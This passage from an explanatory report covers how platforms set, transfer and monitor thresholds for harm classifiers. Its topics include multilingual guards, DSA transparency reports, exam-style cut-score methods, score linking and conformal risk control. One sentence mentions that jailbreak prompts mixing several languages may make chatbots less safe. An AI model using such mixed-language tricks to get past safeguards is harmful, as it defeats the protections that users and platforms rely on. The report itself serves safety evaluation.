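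In the second case, the platform has to decide whose standard applies. A company with one worldwide rule would want a comment to get the same decision everywhere. *MrGuard* (2025), which describes a multilingual guard model, measures this with a consistency score, the share of translated pairs that get the same label in both languages. A guard that labelled everything safe would score perfectly, so the score is useful only alongside error rates.

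*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. The researchers built a test from 17 sets of AI rules in 13 jurisdictions, working in each original language and treating Canadian French separately from French. Under this standard, a guard that ignored local rules and judged content the same way everywhere would be wrong wherever those rules differ. Ten native speakers judged each item in a sample, and on average they agreed with the test's labels 81.6% of the time, so even a fairly explicit local rule leaves room for disagreement.

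Differences like these follow national borders as much as languages. A Portuguese threshold based on Brazilian readers might not suit Portugal.

### An English threshold in 13 other languages

In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested thresholds directly on 25 *decision models*, which are language models that return a probability for each possible answer to a question, such as whether a request is harmful. An application accepts the most likely answer if its probability reaches a threshold. For each model, the researchers chose a threshold that made 95% of the accepted English answers correct, then applied it to translations of the same questions.

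| Language | Accepted answers that were correct, using the English threshold | Answers accepted after raising the threshold to restore 95% |
|---|---|---|
| English | 95.0% | 85% |
| German | 93.6% | 80% |
| Arabic | 92.4% | 72% |
| Thai | 91.8% | 67% |
| Swahili | 90.6% | 62% |
| Tamil | 90.0% | 60% |

In Tamil, the share of accepted answers that were wrong doubled from 5% to 10%. Across the 13 languages, accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points but confidence fell by only 1.8. A separate threshold restored the accuracy of accepted answers but left far more questions to people or other models. This was partly because confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones less well, with the AUC falling from 89.5% to 85.3% in Tamil.

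These results combine safety with other tasks, such as exam questions, and the threshold applies to confidence in an answer rather than to a harm score. On the four safety tests alone, confidence again fell less than accuracy:

| Safety test | Accuracy in English | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX (toxicity) | 56.6% | −6.1 | −1.3 |
| PolyGuardPrompts (harmful requests) | 90.8% | −4.7 | −1.5 |
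| MultiJail (harmful requests) | 84.0% | −3.5 | −1.5 |
| SEA-SafeguardBench (harmful requests) | 89.6% | −1.1 | −1.0 |

Some losses were much larger than the averages. On the toxicity test, accuracy fell by 37 points in Swahili and 20 in Thai. The models' outputs often didn't match that test's labels even in English, so the test may be unusually hard.

Setting a threshold for each language took little data. With 50 labelled items per language, accuracy on the remaining items was 93.7%, and with 200 it was 94.7%. But choosing a different model could matter more than moving the threshold. All eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost at least 13.6 points of accuracy in Tamil, while none of the other 17 lost more than 5.7.

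### Why multilingual tests can look too good

Du and colleagues also compared human translations with translations by a language model. In all 23 comparisons, the 25 models were on average more accurate on the machine translations. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, they scored 87.1% on machine translations and 81.2% on human ones. This is probably because machine translations stay closer to the English originals, which makes them easier for models trained mostly on English.

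This casts doubt on some of the good results for multilingual guards. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that English tests can't show whether a guard's decisions carry over to other languages. Its small model scored 86.1 on both PolyGuardPrompts and the developers' own multilingual test, which the developers find reassuring. But both tests consist of translated English data, so both could miss errors the model makes on what people write in their own languages.

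*IndicGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 of 0.88 over 11 languages, with little variation between them. That is encouraging, but a guard can have the same F1 in two languages and make different errors in each. For example, it might catch 98% of harmful messages with 80% precision in one language, and 80% with 98% precision in the other. Speakers of the first language would then have many more harmless messages blocked, while speakers of the second would see much more abuse. *IndicGuard* also infers that its threshold is calibrated because it performs about equally well on users' messages and chatbots' replies, but equal performance doesn't test calibration.

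Some developers hope to cover languages without having test data for each one. *CREST* (2025) describes a guard for 100 languages whose developers grouped similar languages and trained it on only 13. This could give some protection to languages that would otherwise have none. A customer would still need labelled examples in the other 87 languages to find out whether the threshold works there.

Dialects and mixed-language messages make separate thresholds harder to apply. Suppose a platform uses a threshold of 0.8 for English and 0.6 for Hindi, and a comment written in a mix of both scores 0.7. The platform must either pick one of the two thresholds or test mixed comments separately. Mixing languages may also help people evade safeguards. Zhang and colleagues cite Yoo and colleagues (2025), who found signs that chatbots become less safe when a jailbreak prompt combines several languages.

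### What companies disclose about each language

Microsoft says it trained and tested its text classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It warns that accuracy and false positive rates may vary in other languages, and tells customers to run their own tests. The eight include only six of the European Union's 24 official languages. OpenAI's information for developers mentions its current model's gains across 40 languages but gives no figures for individual languages.

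Under the EU's Digital Services Act, services must report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must also break down their accuracy figures by each official language. Standard templates for these reports took effect in July 2025, and the first reports using them came out in February 2026.

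*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines those reports for the eight largest social media platforms. The table gives each platform's overall figures.

| Platform | Breakdown | Precision | Harmful items caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | All 24 languages | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | All 24 languages | 97% | 73% |
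| LinkedIn | 22 languages | 98% | 87% |
| X | 7 languages | 99.8% | 99% |
| Snapchat | By country | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | By country | 98% | 94% |
| YouTube | By country | 86% | 0.15% |
| Pinterest | None | 96% | 93% |

Only Facebook and Instagram fully met the language requirement. Trujillo and colleagues describe LinkedIn's figures as broken down by language in one place and by country in another. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of content, which would also prevent it from using a separate threshold for each language. Country is a poor substitute for language in places such as Belgium, where people post in several languages.

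The overall figures are too different to take at face value. They put the share of harmful posts missed at 99.85% for YouTube's classifiers and 6% for TikTok's, so the two companies very likely count harmful posts differently. Facebook reported 100% accuracy although it caught only about half of the harmful items, which is possible because most posts are harmless.

Even complete figures wouldn't show whether a platform did worse in one language because of a badly placed threshold, a poor ranking or a lower base rate. Outsiders also have little chance of checking the figures against individual decisions because, as *Trading nuance for scale?* points out, the law doesn't require platforms to report the language of the content they moderate.

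## How can a threshold be set and carried over to a new classifier?

A platform has to set a threshold for its classifier and try to keep the same standard when it adopts a new one. Exam boards have the same two tasks. They decide which score is good enough to pass, then try to keep that standard steady when next year's questions are harder.

### Setting a pass mark

Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, describe eight ways to set a pass mark. All depend on judgement, and equally qualified panels can set different marks.

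In the *Angoff method*, judges picture someone who only just deserves to pass. They estimate the chance that this person would answer each question correctly, then add up these chances to get the pass mark. With estimates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 on a three-question test, the pass mark is 1.9. The method would work on the Berkeley hate speech scale, where reviewers could estimate the answer to each of the ten questions for a comment that only just deserves removal.

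An ordinary classifier has no separate questions to add up, so reviewers judge borderline items directly. They pick out real comments that only just deserve removal, and the platform sets its threshold at the median score of those comments. Zieky and Perie call the equivalent for tests the *borderline group method*. If the comments' scores vary widely, say from 0.2 to 0.9, the method isn't working, perhaps because the reviewers disagree about the policy or the classifier is measuring something else.

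In the *bookmark method*, judges work through a test's questions from easiest to hardest and place a bookmark at the first one that a borderline test taker would have less than a 67% chance of answering correctly. Reviewers can do much the same with comments sorted by harm score, marking the point where action should begin. They should also keep reading past the bookmark, as Zieky and Perie advise test judges to do. In the list of ten invented comments, a reviewer working upwards would stop at the remark about families, which scores 0.35, and then find that the next two comments are harmless. Those comments are ranked in the wrong order, and moving the bookmark can't correct that.

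The *contrasting groups method* suits harm scores best, because reviewers can judge the content itself. They label a sample spread evenly over the range where the threshold might fall, without seeing the scores. The platform then works out the share of harmful items in each score band and smooths out the random ups and downs, for example by averaging each band with its neighbours. Here is an invented example with 50 comments per band:

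| Score | Judged harmful | Share harmful | Smoothed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 12 | 24% | |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 21 | 42% | 35% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 19 | 38% | 49% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 33 | 66% | 62% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 41 | 82% | 81% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 47 | 94% | |

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the threshold belongs at the score at which half the comments are harmful, about 0.66. If removing a harmless comment is twice as bad as leaving up a harmful one, it belongs at the score at which two-thirds are harmful, about 0.78. Both thresholds follow from the cost formula, but here labels are used to estimate the share of harmful comments at each score, instead of assuming the scores are calibrated.

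Panels take a lot of time. Zieky and Perie recommend 10 to 15 judges, and in their example, setting pass marks for 12 school tests takes 312 judge-days. A platform that held a two-day meeting of 13 reviewers for each of four harm categories in five languages would need 520 judge-days. Judges usually make a first round of judgements, see how many people would fail, and judge again. Officials may then adjust the result for policy reasons. For a platform, the equivalent of the failure rate is the number of posts a day that a proposed threshold would remove.

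### Finding the matching score

A platform that has settled on a threshold can use *linking* to avoid repeating all this for every new classifier. Linking means finding which score on one instrument corresponds to a given score on another. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, describes several ways to collect the data, the simplest of which is to have one group of people take both tests. This design suits classifiers even better, because people get tired or learn from the first test, while scoring a comment doesn't change it. The platform needs only an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of items that both classifiers score.

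*Equipercentile linking* matches scores that have the same share of items above them. If F(x) is the share of items scoring x or less on the old classifier, and G is the same function for the new one, the score that matches x is

e(x) = G⁻¹(F(x))

For example, suppose a platform runs both classifiers on 10,000 recent comments, and the old threshold of 0.70 flags 400 of them. The platform sorts the comments by their new scores and finds that the 400th-highest is 0.52, so a threshold of 0.52 keeps the volume the same. If it also bans users at an old score of 0.90, which flags 100 comments, it uses the 100th-highest new score as the new ban threshold. This needs no labels. If the 10,000 comments were chosen at random, a threshold of 0.52 should flag between about 3.6% and 4.4% of all traffic.

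The platform should then count how many comments both classifiers flag. If the number is 300, a quarter of the old flags are gone and 100 comments that used to stay up are now flagged, even though the total is the same. Reading the 200 comments on which the classifiers disagree takes a few hours and shows whether the swap is an improvement.

Averaging the new scores of comments that scored about 0.70 on the old classifier gives the wrong threshold, because that average is a prediction, and predictions are pulled towards the overall average. Suppose the old scores average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the new ones average 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.12, and the correlation is 0.75. Matching the averages and spreads pairs 0.70 with 0.04 + (0.12/0.15) × (0.70 − 0.10), which is 0.52. Linear prediction multiplies the second term by the correlation and gives 0.40, a threshold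 that would flag more comments than before. Predicting the old score from a new score of 0.40 gives 0.44, not 0.70.

### When are two scores interchangeable?

Test makers use the term *equating* only when the link between two scores is good enough for either to replace the other. Moses presents the five conditions for equating that Paul Holland and Neil Dorans listed in 2006, with some later additions. The table applies the original five to a change of vendor.

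| Condition | Meaning | After a change of vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Both tests measure the same thing | Usually broken: categories and policies differ, and one score may be a likelihood and the other a severity |
| Equal reliability | Both are equally precise | Usually broken: one classifier may react more to small changes in wording |
| Symmetry | Converting a score and converting it back returns the original | Kept by equipercentile linking, if few scores are tied |
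| Equity | Test takers have no reason to prefer either test | Broken for anyone whose post only one of the classifiers would flag |
| Population invariance | The conversion is the same for every group | Often broken between languages, topics and communities |

An added requirement is that people should take both tests under the same conditions. Two classifiers would not meet it if one saw a whole conversation and the other saw only the latest message, even if they came from the same vendor.

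Moses calls these conditions aspirations, and even two versions of the same exam rarely meet them perfectly. A weaker link can still be useful, but it depends on the group that supplied the data. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, proposed measures of how much a link differs between groups. A platform can check this by repeating the equipercentile calculation for each language or section of its site. If 0.70 corresponds to 0.52 for English comments and 0.61 for German ones, a single converted threshold would change how the platform treats one language relative to the other. The anchor set also has to resemble the platform's traffic, because a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless comments would give a different conversion from a random sample.

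### Matching the volume or the error rate

Keeping the volume the same makes sense if reviewers can read only so many comments, but less sense if the platform chose the threshold to limit mistakes. Suppose reviewers label the whole invented sample and find 400 harmful comments and 9,600 harmless ones.

| | Old classifier at 0.70 | New classifier at 0.52 | New classifier at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
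| What stays the same | | Volume | False positive rate |
| Comments flagged | 400 | 400 | 470 |
| Harmful comments flagged | 280 | 320 | 350 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 120 | 80 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 1.25% | 0.83% | 1.25% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 20% | 12.5% |

The new classifier is better, but who benefits depends on the threshold. At 0.52, fewer users lose harmless comments and the platform catches more abuse. At 0.45, users lose as many harmless comments as before, but the platform catches much more abuse and reviewers have 70 more comments to read. If the new classifier were worse, matching the volume would hide the decline, because reviewers would still get 400 comments.

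Some providers could do this matching for their customers. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a method from Cisco AI Defense that converts each version's raw scores to a scale on which every score corresponds to a fixed false positive rate. With every version, 1% of harmless items score at least 0.3 on this scale, 0.1% score at least 0.5, and 0.01% score at least 0.7. After retraining the classifier, the provider refits the conversion on harmless items, so customers can keep their thresholds.

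In a test on credit-card fraud, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate flagged 1.02% of legitimate transactions that Berlin hadn't used to fit the conversion, and the threshold for 0.01% flagged 0.0093%. Both rates were close to their targets, but legitimate card payments are probably more uniform than harmless speech, and the test used one model, not a series of updates. The scale also fixes only the false positive rate. Berlin points out that a classifier that no longer caught much could still fit it.

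### How many labels does it take?

To estimate a rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a platform needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating a false positive rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 harmless items. Berlin's simpler rule gives 1,600, and it gives 16,000 for estimating a rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points. The platform needs a sample of this size for each language because error rates differ between languages. It also needs an estimate for each category, but reviewers can label the same comments for hate, violence and the other categories at once.

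If harm is rare, the platform can estimate the false positive rate with less labeling. It scores 1,500 random comments, and reviewers label only the ones above the threshold. If 30 are above it and 15 of those are harmless, the rate is about 15 in 1,500, or 1%. A few harmful comments among the other 1,470 would hardly change this estimate.

There is no such shortcut for estimating the false negative rate. Estimating a rate of 10% to within five percentage points takes about 140 harmful comments. If 1% of comments are harmful, a random sample would need 14,000 comments to include that many. Wu and Resnick recommend using the classifier's scores to choose which items to label, so that rare high scores get enough labels. One option is to label the same number of items from each score band. Another is *Neyman allocation*, which gives more labels to bands that are large or contain a mixture of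 harmful and harmless items.

Either way, the platform has to weight each label by how many comments it represents. If reviewers label 200 of 9,000 low-scoring comments and find one harmful comment, it counts as 45 missed harmful comments. Finding none or two would change that estimate by 45, so the platform needs many labels for low-scoring comments even though nearly all of them will be harmless.

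### A guarantee with conditions

The methods so far estimate an error rate after someone has picked a threshold. With *conformal risk control*, the platform instead sets the highest error rate it will accept, and the method calculates the threshold. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) proved in *Conformal Risk Control* that this works for any classifier, however badly calibrated, under the assumptions below.

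To limit misses to a share α, the platform takes a random sample of n harmful items and chooses the highest threshold that misses k of them, where

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 199 harmful items and a limit of 10%, k can be at most 19. Adding 1 to the numerator counts the next, unseen item as a miss, which corrects for choosing the threshold on the same data. With fewer than nine harmful items and the same limit, no value of k satisfies the formula, so the platform has to flag everything.

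The guarantee is that the chance of missing the next harmful item is at most 10%, averaged over all the samples the platform might have drawn. The miss rate for any one sample can be higher. With 199 items and a threshold that misses 19, the true miss rate will typically be between 8% and 12%, with an almost even chance of being above 10%. A stricter version, which *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares with the original, keeps the rate below the limit for all but a chosen fraction of samples. To be 95% sure of staying under 10%, the platform could allow only 12 misses among the 199. This would require a lower threshold, which would flag more harmless comments.

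Both versions require the error to change in only one direction as the threshold rises. Precision can both rise and fall, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee can then fail badly.

They also assume *exchangeability*, meaning that the labelled and future items were equally likely to arrive in any order. A random sample of this month's harmful comments roughly satisfies this for the rest of the month. A public test set doesn't, and neither does last year's sample after an election or the spread of a new slang term. According to *ConformalGuard* (2026), which applies a related method to emails, the limit on the false positive rate rises by the *total variation distance* between the old and new harmless items, which is the largest difference in how often any kind of item occurs in the two sets. With a limit of 1% and a distance of 5 percentage points, the method guarantees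 only that the rate is at most 6%.

A guarantee that holds for users overall can also fail for some groups. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which studies the actions AI systems take through software tools, shows that the guaranteed limit for a subgroup is the overall limit divided by the subgroup's share of cases. If a tenth of harmful comments are in Welsh, a platform could miss all the Welsh ones and still keep its overall miss rate to 10%. The paper's solution is to calibrate separately for each group, and to recalibrate with fresh labels when the model changes.

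Difficult cases are another such group. In *When accuracy hides risk* (2026), a system judged from surgical videos whether a safety condition had been met. With false confirmations limited to 10%, the overall rate was 9.9% to 10.1%, but the rate on videos that experts disagreed about was 17% to 21%. A stricter version of the limit, designed to hold with high probability, barely helped. A separate limit for disputed videos lowered the error rate on them, but it also reduced one model's rate of timely correct confirmations from 33% to 11%. Veiled threats and reclaimed slurs are similarly difficult cases in moderation, and limiting errors on them could reduce correct detections just as much.

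### Keeping the threshold honest

A threshold needs checking for as long as it is in use. A reasonable routine has four parts:

1. **Pin the version.** The platform requests a dated model by name, or runs its own copy, and keeps any prompt fixed. This costs almost nothing until the provider retires the model.
2. **Rescore an anchor set every week.** A few thousand comments per language are enough, and nobody has to label them again. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a similar control set for public benchmarks. If its scores change, the benchmark's maintainers should rescore every model.
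3. **Label a fresh random sample every few months,** and after any big change in content. For five languages with 1,500 comments each, at a minute per comment, this takes 125 hours.
4. **Record every threshold** with the evidence for it.

The second and third parts detect different problems. The text in an anchor set never changes, so if its scores move, the classifier has changed. If those scores are steady while scores on live comments drift, the content has changed. Even if neither moves, the classifier may be making more mistakes, for example because people have invented an insult that it scores as harmless, and finding those mistakes requires fresh labels.

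Zieky and Perie suggest documenting a pass mark as though someone will later have to reconstruct and defend it. For a harm threshold, the record might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Vendor's dated version, harassment score |
| Threshold | 0.52, set on 1 December 2026 |
| Content | Spanish comments on news stories |
| Target | False positive rate of 1% or less |
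| Result | 13 of 1,500 harmless comments flagged: 0.9%, with a 95% range of 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Labels | Two reviewers per comment, under the November 2026 policy |
| Next check | 1 March 2027 |

The range extends above the target, so the platform could not be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%. For that, it would have needed to find no more than eight false positives.

### How well do such routines work?

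Zhang and Yang offer the most direct evidence on anchor sets, though their models scored research proposals rather than harmful content. Their test uses 48 anchor proposals and about 200 requests to the models. It first checks whether the new version gives most proposals the same score or can no longer separate good proposals from bad ones. If so, nobody should use the new version. The test then checks whether the two versions' rankings agree with each other less than each version's rankings agree with its own on a second run. If so, the user should keep the old version or rescore everything. If neither problem appears but more than 10% of items have crossed the threshold, converting the scores should be enough.

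Zhang and Yang fixed these limits before trying them on OpenAI's update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. On the anchors, the new version was stricter and 12.5% of items crossed the threshold, which was enough to call for a conversion under their test. On a larger set of proposals, the new version was also stricter, but 33% of items crossed. A conversion based on the anchors reduced this to 19%. The anchors therefore correctly indicated that the new version was stricter but greatly understated the size of the problem, probably because Zhang and Yang had built the set partly from clearly good and clearly flawed proposals. A random sample of a platform's own comments should give a better estimate.

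Automatic monitoring can quickly detect a large change in a classifier's live scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared the latest 100 scores with a reference set and raised an alarm when the two distributions differed too much. The monitor correctly detected 86.8% of the changes, after about 40 items on average. But Leong created most of the changes by replacing harmless prompts with mainly harmful ones, a far more drastic change than the gradual arrival of new slang. An alarm also doesn't show whether accuracy has fallen, because the monitor compares only scores.

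Vendors have begun to build parts of the routine into their products. Moderation API's *Thresholds* describes a chart of recent scores that shows how many items a new threshold would affect, and a "shadow" mode that scores live content without flagging it. Another tool suggests thresholds from cases that moderators have resolved, ideally a few hundred. The suggestions maximise agreement with the moderators, which treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. They also depend on which items reached the review queue. Under the default settings, content scoring below 0.5 normally stays up without review, so the resolved cases would include few of the harmful comments that the classifier had scored too low. Adding some random low-scoring comments to the queue would fix this.

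According to OpenAI's *Moderation*, developers should base their first decision on the built-in flag and can use the scores for logging, audit trails and review queues. A platform needs both the logged scores and the text for linking later. Neither company's guide reports how thresholds tuned this way perform afterwards. Pinterest has published much better evidence for its system of regular relabelling, but that system estimates how common certain content is and doesn't choose thresholds for removing it.

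A small site can't spare 125 hours for labelling every few months. It can still run the old and new classifiers on a few thousand of its own comments, set the new threshold so that both flag the same number, and read the comments that only one of them flags. A site leaving Perspective has to collect its Perspective scores before the service closes, but it can read the comments later.
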